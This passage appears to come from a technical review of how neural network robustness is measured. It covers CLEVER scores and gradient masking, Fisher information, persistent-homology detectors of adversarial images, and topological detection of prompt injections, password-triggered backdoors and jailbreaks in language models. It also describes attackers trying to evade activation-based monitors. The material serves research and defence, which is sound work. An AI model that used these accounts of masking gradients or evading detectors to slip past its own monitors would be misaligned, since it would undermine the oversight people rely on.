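The theorem is sound, but computing the maximum in its denominator is not feasible for a large network. CLEVER estimates that maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and recorded the largest gradient norm in each batch. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper end, to these 500 values and used its upper end point as the estimate. One score for one target class takes about half a million gradient computations.

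A valid lower bound can never exceed the size of a perturbation that fools the network, but the CLEVER score sometimes did. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the score was larger than the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for small L2 changes, on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other ImageNet networks, the figure was at most 4%. On a small CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as target, the mean score was 0.599, while the attack's mean perturbation was only 0.262. Weng and colleagues checked that the Weibull curve fitted the batch maxima well, but the sampled gradients can miss a steep region even when the fit is good.

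Random samples easily miss steep regions, and Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to hide them on purpose. He takes an undefended network and adds a step that rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Yet an attacker can fool it almost exactly as before. CLEVER formally applies only to functions without jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp meets that condition, and random points will still almost never land on a ramp.

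This is an example of gradient masking, where a network's gradients no longer help a search find harmful perturbations that still exist. It can also happen by accident. If we multiply the last layer's weights in the toy network by 100, the margin becomes 50 and the probability of "left" differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, and its computed gradient is zero. The scaling doesn't change the network's answer to any picture, so a perturbation of 0.034 still flips its answer to this one.

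Goodfellow summarized his criticism as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also objected that CLEVER fails silently, since a network can score well either because it is robust or because its gradients have vanished.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids the rounding of probabilities, and that they meant it for designers who know what their network contains. A designer who knows about a staircase can work around it by rounding the input as usual but treating that step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.

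They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking steps, reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3 and applying JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with the reduced colours and 0.115 with JPEG. The masking no longer inflated the score, and all three averages were below the 0.206 that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on the plain network.

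The reply deals with masking that the tester knows about. It does not answer the objection about silent failure, because a network can learn a steep, narrow ramp on its own, and the tester would not know to remove it. CLEVER is best treated as an estimate that may be too high or too low. If an attack succeeds below the score, the score was too high, but when attacks fail, the score does not prove that no attack below it can succeed.

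Searching for the places where a network's output changes fastest is more informative than random sampling, but it still gives only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Croce and colleagues searched near each test image for the two points with the largest ratio of output change to distance, using networks from the RobustBench collection. They repeated the search with the network cut off after successive layers, and found that the adversarially trained networks were smoother than a normally trained one at every layer. This suggests that adversarial training reduces sensitivity throughout the network, although it rewards a stable final answer and could in principle have left the early layers as sensitive as before.

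### Fisher information

A Lipschitz constant treats all changes in the scores alike. Fisher information instead measures how fast the output probabilities change. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, the Fisher information matrix at the input $x$ is

$$F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\log p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)^{\top}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two distributions differ. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$. A tiny perturbation of a given size therefore changes the probabilities most along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue gives the strength of the effect.

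With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|\nabla g\|_2^2$, where $g$ is again the gap between the scores. For the toy picture, it is 0.235 × 221, or about 52. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 raises it to 147, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Neither change moves the nearest misclassified picture. The eigenvalue describes infinitesimal changes in probability, so it can't be used to guarantee that the answer stays the same under a perturbation of finite size.

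Kenway (2018), in *Vulnerability of Deep Learning*, had proposed using the leading eigenvector to find dangerous perturbations, and Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, used the same matrix to build a sensitivity measure for image classifiers. For a loss $\ell$, their influence measure is

$$\nabla\ell\;F^{+}\,\nabla\ell^{\top},$$

where $F^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $F$, which inverts it only along directions that affect the output. The measure is the largest squared change in the loss per unit of squared change in the output distribution.

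Shu and Zhu designed their influence measure not to depend on units. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the Jacobian norm falls by a factor of 255, but the influence measure stays the same. This also lets them compare perturbations of inputs with perturbations of weights, or perturbations of weights in different kinds of layer.

The drawback of this invariance is that, for perturbations of a whole image, the measure reflects only the odds against the correct label and not how large a perturbation the attacker needs. With the cross-entropy loss and two classes, the gradients cancel and the measure reduces to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The same happens with more classes if the gradients of their scores are linearly independent.

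That fits what Shu and Zhu found. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the images with the highest values were hard even for people to classify. The measure also detected planted outliers, made by overlapping two digits, better than the Jacobian norm. When they perturbed one pixel at a time, there were fewer inputs than classes, so the cancellation was incomplete and they could use the measure to find which pixels to attack.

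In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) return to the size of the eigenvalue. They average the largest eigenvalue of $F$ over test images, and separately average its reciprocal. For their images, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, the full matrix would have about 23 billion entries. They don't need to write it out, because $F = Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$, where $Q$ has one column of gradients per class and $\Lambda$ contains the class probabilities.

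Power iteration starts with any vector $b$, computes $Q(\Lambda(Q^{\top}b))$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the leading eigenvector, and the factor by which each step stretches it approaches the largest eigenvalue.

Their alternative adapts Hutchinson's method, which was originally used to estimate the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. It draws random vectors $z$ and keeps the largest value of $z^{\top}Fz/z^{\top}z$. This value can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of $F$, so the method can only underestimate it, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost never close to the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. In a test with 1,000 draws on random matrices with 10,000 dimensions, the estimate was 97% to 99.8% too low, depending on the number of classes.

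Zhang and colleagues therefore apply it to a smaller matrix with the same largest eigenvalue and one row per class. That cut the error to 14% with 10 classes, but the error was still 74% with 1,000. For 10 classes, computing the small matrix's largest eigenvalue exactly took under two milliseconds and was the fastest option, so no estimate is needed.

One study compared four architectures on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a different attack that changes the input in steps that increase the loss, while keeping the total change within an L-infinity limit, here 8/255.

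| Network | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 55% | 95% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 125 | 23% | 89% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77 | 39% | 97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14% | 56% |

The average reciprocal ranks the networks in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack. The average eigenvalue reverses the order of ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, and neither average matches the PGD ranking. With only four networks, one matching ranking is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 across images, but with a Lipschitz estimate rather than attack results. Both quantities come from gradients at the same image, so some agreement is expected.

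Other results in the paper count against the measure. Adversarial training cut ResNet18's average eigenvalue by 66%. The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was used in that training, fell by a similar 68%, but PGD's fell by only 13%. ResNet18 also had a higher average eigenvalue on chest X-rays (5.95) than on ImageNet (1.11), yet the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet pictures. A measure that leaves out the margin can easily go wrong in this way, because a network's output may change steeply with its input and still be far from a different prediction.

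Zhang and colleagues also used products of layer norms to predict a robustness ranking, with ViT-B-16 most robust, then ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. In the table above, VGG16 comes first instead of third. VGG16 also beat ResNet18, 5.07 to 1.28, in a separate comparison on MNIST that used the reciprocal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VGG16's gradients may be smoother on such simple images. The failed prediction is not surprising, because norm products badly overstate the sensitivity of real networks.

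MNIST also complicated another comparison. ResNet18 was so confident on its digits that the average reciprocal reached 24,511, against 186 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues excluded the data set as an outlier before concluding that their measures agreed with the others. The extreme value correctly indicated low vulnerability, since the attacks succeeded on only 1% to 2% of digits.

### Kenway's renormalisation-group proposal

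Kenway, a physicist, used the Fisher matrix in a theory of why deep networks are fragile. The theory borrows the renormalisation group, a method for calculating how the description of a physical system changes as one averages over finer details to view it at larger scales. Repeated averaging often brings the description to a fixed point, where it stops changing. Some small departures from the fixed point die away under further averaging, while others, which physicists call relevant, grow at every step.

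Kenway treated each layer of a network as one such step. His networks are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, an older design in which units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on the weights. For a given input, each layer has a probability distribution over its units, which a list of numbers called couplings describes. Kenway assumed that in a well-trained, deep enough network, the couplings settle at a fixed point, with a different one for each distinct output. Near a fixed point $g^*$, the couplings $g^{(k)}$ at layer $k$ obey

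$$g^{(k+1)}-g^{*}\approx T\,(g^{(k)}-g^{*}),$$

where $T$ is the stability matrix. An eigenvalue of $T$ above 1 marks a relevant direction. If it is 1.5, a departure along that direction grows about 3,300-fold in 20 layers, so an invisible change to the input could end at the wrong fixed point. If no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the theory predicts errors only on inputs that people would find ambiguous too.

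To test a trained network, one would sample its units in neighbouring layers, measure how they vary together and solve linear equations for $T$. Multiplying the stability matrices of successive layers then gives the Fisher matrix, whose leading eigenvector is the perturbation suspected to be dangerous. Kenway called the computations "fairly demanding" but thought they might be worthwhile for safety-critical systems.

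The paper contains no experiments. In a follow-up, *Protection against Cloning for Deep Learning* (2018), Kenway used the same framework to propose imperceptible changes to a network's outputs that would stop attackers from copying its weights and searching the copy for weaknesses. No one else appears to have published a test of the diagnostic scheme. For an ordinary classifier, power iteration finds the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix without this framework, so the theory's contribution is its explanation, above all the claim that vulnerability comes from depth.

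One result from Zhang and colleagues fits that claim. On CIFAR-10, the average reciprocal eigenvalue was 9.6 for ResNet18 and 3.2 for ResNet34, which uses the same building blocks but has more layers. But this compares only two networks, the theory does not directly cover networks of this kind, and nobody estimated a stability matrix for either.

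## Measuring the internal response with graphs and topology

A Jacobian norm or a Lipschitz constant sums up a network's response in one number, so it can't show which units carried the signal. Some researchers have tried to describe the whole internal response by representing the network as a graph or by studying the shape that its activations form. They want to detect manipulated inputs and learn why the manipulation works, but so far they have had much more success with detection.

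### The induced graph

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, draw every unit as a node and give the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$ in the next layer the strength

$$\phi(u,v)=|w_{uv}\,h_u|,$$

where $h_u$ is the activation of $u$ and $w_{uv}$ is the weight. The result is the induced graph. It has the same nodes for every input, but the strengths of its connections depend on the input. The absolute value makes a strong inhibiting signal count as much as a strong exciting one.

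Here are the strengths in the hand-worked network with two inputs and two hidden units, before and after both inputs rise by 0.1:

| Connection | Input (0.6, 0.3) | Input (0.7, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| h₁ to output | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| h₂ to output | 0 | 0.4 |

The strength of the connection from h₂ to the output rises from 0 to 0.4, and the output falls by the same amount. The graph therefore locates the cause of the fall, which a norm cannot do. It is less helpful for explaining why h₂ was off at the first input. The connections into h₂ already had strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 there, but the graph omits the bias of −1 that kept the unit off.

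### Persistent homology on a graph

A real network has too many connections to inspect one by one. Persistent homology summarises them by adding connections from strongest to weakest and recording when separate pieces appear and merge.

Suppose four units form a chain in which A–B has strength 0.9, B–C has 0.8 and C–D has 0.7. A and B form a piece at 0.9, C joins it at 0.8 and D joins at 0.7, so there is never more than one piece.

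Now let A–B have strength 0.5, C–D 0.4 and B–C 0.1. A piece containing A and B appears at 0.5. At 0.4, C–D appears and forms a second piece because it shares no unit with A–B. The two merge when B–C appears at 0.1. By convention the older piece survives a merger, so the record, called a persistence diagram, contains one piece that is born at 0.5 and never dies, and another that is born at 0.4 and dies at 0.1.

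The diagram depends on how the strengths are arranged as well as on their values. If B–C has strength 0.4 and C–D has 0.1, the three strengths are the same as before, but the chain now grows from one end, so no second piece appears.

Small changes in the strengths change the diagram only slightly. If no strength changes by more than 0.05, no birth or death moves by more than 0.05, although pieces with lifetimes below about 0.1 may appear or disappear. An alteration that barely affects any single connection will therefore be hard to see in the diagram, even if many such changes together change the network's answer.

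The diagram can also fail to show a large change. In the hand-worked network, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but both inputs produce one piece that is born at 0.9 and never dies. The new connection from h₂ to the output joins two units that already belong to the same piece, so it closes a loop and leaves the record of pieces unchanged. Persistent homology can also record loops, but loops in a layered network never fill in. Filling a loop requires triangles, which can't form because units in the same layer aren't connected to each other.

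### Detecting altered images

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, introduced these diagrams as a way to detect adversarial examples. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and kept the strongest 1% of connections in each layer. Loops were of little use for detection, so they focused on pieces. Very different parts of a network can produce the same diagram, so they also recorded which units and connections formed the longest-lived pieces.

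They tested several detectors on 450 unaltered digits and 450 they had altered with the Carlini–Wagner attack. One detector compared the long-lived pieces with those typical of each digit, and flagged an image if the best-matching digit differed from the network's answer. At its best setting, it was right 86.4% of the time. Counting the connections in the long-lived pieces worked better, because altered digits usually had more of them. This detector missed 10 altered digits and flagged 18 unaltered ones, so it was right 96.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 98.4% on digits altered more heavily, so that the network was confident in its wrong answer.

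These figures depend on how long a piece must last to be counted. When Gebhart and Schrater lowered the minimum lifetime from 0.1 to 0.05, accuracy on the lightly altered digits fell to 81.6%, and the detector missed 158 of the 450. They compared the settings on the test digits, so the best figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

Detectors tested only against attackers who did not know about them have often failed later, as Gebhart and Schrater noted about earlier methods. They wrote that they could not envision an attack that would do much damage to their own detectors, but they did not try to build one.

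Two years later, Gebhart and colleagues used the same approach to study what adversarial perturbations do inside a network. They trained four-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Most altered images had more connections in their long-lived pieces than the originals did. The researchers checked whether the added connections were also present for unaltered images of the target class, as would be expected if a perturbation that turns a cat into a "dog" switched on the parts of the network that respond to dogs. They did not find this pattern, and the added connections did not belong to any particular class.

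They also trained a classifier on the long-lived pieces of unaltered images and tested it on those of altered images. It recovered the true class for 70% to 83% of the altered images, although the network misclassified all of them. Gebhart and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works through the structure that the original image activates, and that it changes the answer only further downstream.

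The recovery result is weaker evidence than it looks. An altered image is almost identical to the original, so its connections in the early layers will have nearly the same strengths. A classifier that uses those connections could recover the true class simply because the image has barely changed, which is also why a person can still recognize it. To show that the graph adds something, one would have to compare this classifier with one trained on the pixels.

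### The hypothesis about barely trained connections

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) proposed a more specific explanation in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*. Networks often have more weights than training examples, and engineers can remove most of the weights after training without losing accuracy. Goibert and colleagues inferred that ordinary inputs rely on a small set of well-trained connections, and hypothesized that adversarial inputs also send signals through the other connections, which training barely changed and which carry no useful information.

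To select these connections, they compared each weight's size after training with its size before. In each layer they studied, they kept the connections with the smallest values of

$$|W_{uv}|-|W^{\text{init}}_{uv}|,$$

where $W^{\text{init}}$ is the weight at the start of training. They kept 2.5% of the connections for MNIST, 5% for Fashion-MNIST, 27.5% for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 30% for CIFAR-10. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 they used only the last convolutional and linear layers. The selection does not depend on the input, so every image's diagram describes the same connections. Gebhart and colleagues, by contrast, had studied a different set of connections for each image.

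This rule selects the connections that training strengthened least, which aren't always the ones it changed least. A weight that goes from 0.3 to −0.3 scores 0, the same as one that never moved. A weight that goes from 0.5 to 0.01 scores −0.49, so the rule picks it first, although training changed it a great deal.

Goibert and colleagues used small convolutional networks called LeNets for the two easier data sets, and larger ResNets for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They made altered images with projected gradient descent, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. In the main tests, they trained the detector only on unaltered images.

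They compared it with two established detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for a class, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. The local-intrinsic-dimension detector (LID) estimates how many directions the nearby activations spread out in, from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The usual score for such detectors is the AUC, the probability that a random altered image looks more suspicious to the detector than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. Here are the scores on SVHN for a gradient attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.01:

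| Detector | Trained on unaltered images only | Trained on altered images too |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| LID | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 | 0.772 |

The detector based on persistence diagrams outperformed the other two on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and did about as well as them on CIFAR-10. It detected gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks almost as well as on ordinary ones, while the other two became less accurate.

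A simpler baseline helps separate the effect of topology from that of connection strength. It used the strengths of the selected connections as a plain list and ignored their arrangement. It was competitive with LID and Mahalanobis on the LeNets but did worse on harder tasks, so the strengths alone contain some of the signal, and the arrangement seems to matter more in larger networks. However, Goibert and colleagues chose the share of connections that worked best for the diagrams and reused it for the plain list, which gave the diagrams an advantage.

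The results on CIFAR-100 were worse. The diagrams clearly outperformed LID on gradient attacks, but neither method detected the Carlini–Wagner and Boundary attacks well. The experiment also doesn't test the hypothesis directly, because Goibert and colleagues used a pretrained network without having its initial weights, so they selected connections by the size of their final weights alone.

### Measures of the weights alone

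Another group of measures comes from complex network theory, which physicists use to study systems such as power grids and city streets. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, applied two such measures to trained networks. The strength of a node is the sum of the weights on all its incoming and outgoing connections:

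$$s_k=\sum_i w_{ik}+\sum_j w_{kj}.$$

Layer fluctuation is the standard deviation of these strengths within a layer. In the hand-worked network, h₁ has incoming weights of 1 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3, so its strength is 3. h₂ has incoming weights of 1 and 1 and an outgoing weight of −4, so its strength is −2. The hidden layer's fluctuation is therefore 2.5.

La Malfa and colleagues trained hundreds to thousands of networks of each type on MNIST, stopping some early, and sorted them by accuracy. The distribution of weights hardly differed between good and bad networks, especially convolutional ones. Node strengths differed more clearly. They generally became more varied as accuracy rose, and layer fluctuation usually rose too. A single network tracked during training on CIFAR-10 showed similar trends. There were exceptions, including a group of fully connected networks with larger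 initial weights, in which the most accurate networks had less varied node strengths.

These experiments compared the measures with accuracy but not with robustness. The follow-up, *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024), did the same. It added measures that depend on the input, including a unit's total before the activation function and its activation. It found no correlation between node strength and either of these, so the weights attached to a unit are a poor guide to how strongly real inputs drive it.

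Rescaling the weights gives another, mathematical reason to doubt that node strength alone measures robustness. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The ReLU passes the factor of 10 through and the outgoing weight cancels it, so the network gives the same output for every input. Its robustness is therefore unchanged, but the strength of h₁ drops from 3 to 0.3 and the layer fluctuation from 2.5 to 1.15.

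In the induced graph, the same rescaling multiplies the strengths of the connections into h₁ by 10, so comparing the diagrams of two different networks is risky. Rescaling matters less when researchers compare two inputs to the same network, as Gebhart and Goibert did.

### The shape of a language model's activations

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) applied persistent homology to language models by studying a cloud of points rather than a graph of units. Each point represents one prompt, and its coordinates are the model's activations at the prompt's last token in a given layer, typically about 4,000 numbers.

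The method joins any two points in a cloud that are closer together than a threshold, then raises the threshold. When three points are all joined to each other, it fills in the triangle between them. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate pieces. When the threshold passes 1, the sides appear and connect the corners in a loop. When it passes about 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the loop.

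The main experiments covered six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 3 families. The prompts came from TaskTracker, a collection of more than 62,000 examples that each pair a user's request with a retrieved document. In the manipulated examples, the document contains an injected instruction meant to make the model do something else.

For each layer they tested, Fay and colleagues drew 64 random samples of 4,096 activations from the clean prompts and another 64 from the manipulated ones. They reduced each sample to 41 statistics about its pieces and loops, dropped statistics that largely duplicated others, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two kinds of sample apart. The regression made no errors on the test samples for any of these layers in any of the six models.

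In samples of manipulated prompts, the pieces usually merged at larger distances. These samples also had fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. In Mistral 7B, for example, the clean samples had on average about 155 more loops at layer 16 and 166 more at layer 32, but only about 4 more at layer 1. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", although the points lie further apart.

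Scale alone could produce much of the pattern. If we double the size of the square, the sides appear at 2 and the triangles fill the loop at about 2.83, so the loop appears later and lasts longer, but the shape is the same. Only the number of loops is unaffected by scale, and it fell at every layer tested in four of the six models. It rose in the last layer of the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, and showed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

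### Backdoors and adaptive attacks

The evidence about backdoors is weaker. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The classifier again separated the two conditions perfectly, but the geometry was less consistent. In Mistral's early layers, loops formed later when the password was missing. In the deep layers they formed later when it was present, and the gap had grown to 14.6 units of distance by the last layer. The claim that both kinds of attack leave one consistent signature therefore fits injected instructions much better than backdoors.

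According to *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024), Zheng and colleagues showed in 2021 that topological features die at different times in networks with planted backdoors than in clean ones, and used this difference to detect the backdoored networks more accurately than other popular methods. But the 2024 paper also warns that topological studies have often used very simple architectures.

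Fay and colleagues also tested injected instructions from a public contest in which some attackers had tried to evade a detector that reads activations. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the clean group had 12 loops and the attack group only 4. However, the clean group started with 64 pieces and the attack group with 50. Each point starts as its own piece, so the groups apparently differed in size, and smaller groups tend to have fewer loops. The average distance at which pieces merged fell slightly, from 55.4 to 51.7, contrary to the usual pattern. None of the attackers was trying to evade the topological measure.

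### Groups of prompts and single prompts

The topological classifier labels groups of 4,096 activations, so it can score perfectly even if the signal in each prompt is very weak. Suppose a number computed from each activation is normally distributed, and its mean differs between clean and manipulated prompts by a tenth of its standard deviation. The best threshold then labels single prompts correctly 52% of the time. Averages over 4,096 independent prompts have a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations, and the best threshold labels groups correctly 99.9% of the time.

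Simpler methods in the same paper show that the signal in each prompt is strong in this case. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates two groups, labelled single activations from Mistral 7B with 99.5% accuracy at layer 1 and 100% at the four later layers tested. Two other linear methods reached only 87% to 89% at layer 1, but at least 99.5% from layer 8 onwards. Fay and colleagues write that their topological statistics generally outperform the linear methods, especially in early layers. But they used those statistics to label thousands of prompts together, which is easier than labelling single activations.

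The test samples also overlap with the training samples. The 128 samples for a layer contain 524,288 activations drawn from about 62,000 examples, so each example appears in about eight samples. Overlap can't fully explain the results, because 30 samples of only 100 activations from each condition were enough for perfect results in the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B. But that test still has the grouping problem, since a monitor judging one incoming prompt wouldn't have even 100 activations to group.

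Fay and colleagues say they mainly want to describe how the two kinds of activation differ, which a linear classifier does not do. They also propose a measure that works on one prompt at a time. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they plot every unit as a point whose coordinates are its activations in the first and second layers, then add up the lifetimes of the loops in this plot.

In Mistral 7B, manipulated prompts gave lower totals than clean ones in the early layers and higher totals from about layer 12. Shuffling the units removed this difference, so the difference depends on how particular units change from one layer to the next. In Phi-3-mini, however, manipulated prompts gave lower totals throughout. Fay and colleagues compared averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, so the result does not show how well the measure would classify a single prompt.

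### From a different response to a cause

If a network's answer changes, the activations in its last hidden layer must have changed too, since identical activations there would produce identical scores. An internal difference between clean and manipulated inputs is therefore not enough to explain why the network is vulnerable. The difference may be a side effect, or it may come from something else that distinguishes the two sets of inputs.

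In the language-model experiments, the manipulated prompts contain an additional task, often taken from a collection of harmful requests, and the clean ones don't. The classifier might be detecting the additional task or its subject matter rather than whether the model was misled. Inserting harmless tasks of similar length and variety would help distinguish these possibilities.

Fay and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones by sorting the injected instructions into those the model carried out, refused or ignored. They measured how widely activations spread around their nearest neighbours, comparing the variation along the main direction with the variation in all the others. In the middle layers, the spread was higher than for clean prompts when the model obeyed or ignored the injected instruction, and lower when it refused. A higher spread therefore can't be what makes an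 attack succeed, since it also occurs when the attack has no effect on the answer.

Many detectors do not address whether an attack succeeds. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tries to recognise jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety training, from how the uncertainty of the model's predictions changes from token to token in the middle layers. It explicitly leaves out whether the prompt produces a forbidden answer. This is sensible for a filter, which should also catch failed attempts, but we can't learn from the results what makes a jailbreak work.

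To establish a causal claim, researchers need to change the suspected cause and see whether the vulnerability changes too. Part of the evidence Goibert and colleagues offer for their causal claim is that, on CIFAR-10, diagrams of the connections that training strengthened least detected attacks better than diagrams of well-trained connections. This shows which connections are more useful for detecting attacks, but the vulnerability could still lie elsewhere.

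In their other experiment, they intervened on an MNIST network by removing its least-strengthened connections, then attacked what was left with projected gradient descent. Some pruning seemed to help, and about 67% looked like a good amount. They are right to describe the result cautiously, because it comes from one small network and one type of attack. The pruning protocol also retrains the network, which could itself affect robustness. To show that the gain depends on these particular connections, one would have to remove the same share of other connections in the same way and find that this helps less.

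Goibert and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for pruning. In a ReLU network, each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over all active paths from an input to an output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. They suggest that removing paths should make this sum smaller.

But the contributions can be positive or negative, so removing one can increase the magnitude of the sum. At (0.7, 0.4) in the hand-worked network, the path from x₁ through h₁ contributes 3 and the path through h₂ contributes −4, for a total of −1. If we cut the connection from h₁ to the output, the total becomes −4, and the network becomes four times as sensitive to x₁. Its sensitivity to x₂ falls from 7 to 4, so whether the pruning helps depends on which input the attacker can change.

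*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes an attempt by Zhou and colleagues to use topology to repair a network. They used Mapper, which groups similar activations and links groups that share members, and found that larger perturbations produced more groups full of misclassified inputs. They then used the misclassified activations from those groups to refine an adversarially trained MNIST network, but its accuracy improved only marginally.

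In language models, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks cause subtle, structured changes to otherwise normal processing, without disrupting it globally. This is compatible with the large differences that Fay and colleagues saw, since a small but consistent change in each prompt's activations can noticeably alter the shape of the cloud formed by the activations of thousands of prompts. The study also tested skipping the layers that each prompt affected most, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose tendency to refuse had already been removed. Because skipping layers can break a model, the study counted truncated and incoherent answers separately from harmful and harmless ones.

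Some jailbreaks still worked when those layers were skipped. Most of these told the model to play a character who never refuses, and repeated the instruction throughout the prompt. Such prompts affected the answer through more than just the layers with the largest measured change.

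## Searching for the input change that does most harm

The induced graph and its persistence diagrams describe how a network responds to a change that someone has already chosen. To find out how much harm a change can do, a tester has to search for the worst one, and random sampling is a poor way to do that. Suppose a linear scorer multiplies each of its 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.01.

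The attacker increases the score most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering the rest. Each input then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so the score rises by 1.0. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The worst change therefore moves the score 100 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. The chance that random signs raise the score by even 0.1 is less than 1 in 10²³.

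For a linear function with gradient $g$, if each input can change by at most $\varepsilon$ (an L-infinity limit), the largest possible shift in the output is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ with random signs typically shifts the output by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The ratio of the worst shift to the typical one is √n when all n slopes have the same size and 1 when only one input matters. With an L2 limit, the ratio is √n whatever the slopes are, because a random direction in n dimensions typically has only 1/√n of its length along any given direction.

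### Large noise and small attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turned this argument into theorems about classification errors. In the simplest one, an input lies at an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat decision boundary, and the tester adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta\ge\varepsilon$. The chance that the noise carries the input across the boundary is at most

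$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and noise up to ten times the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

A second model explains how a classifier can be accurate, fragile and resistant to noise at once. The data of each class lie in a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier divides the space halfway between them. Neither class may be too concentrated: its density must stay below A times that of an even spread. Sutton and colleagues proved these upper limits:

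| Quantity | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs misclassified | ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2) |
| Share that no attack of size δ can fool | ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) |
| Chance of an error after random noise of size up to δ | A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2) |

With ε = 0.05, n = 10,000 and A = 1, the classifier gets at most two inputs in a million wrong, and an attack of size 0.1 fails on at most two in a million. Yet random noise of up to 0.5, five times the size of the attack, causes an error at most 0.4% of the time. This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every input is about 0.05 from the boundary.

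The last limit goes to zero as n grows only if δ stays fixed in the L2 norm. If δ is instead fixed in the L-infinity norm, its L2 size can grow with √n and the guarantee can fail. A small gap between the classes is enough to hide the fragility from random tests. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, with no gap, and found that random noise keeps a constant chance of causing an error however large n becomes.

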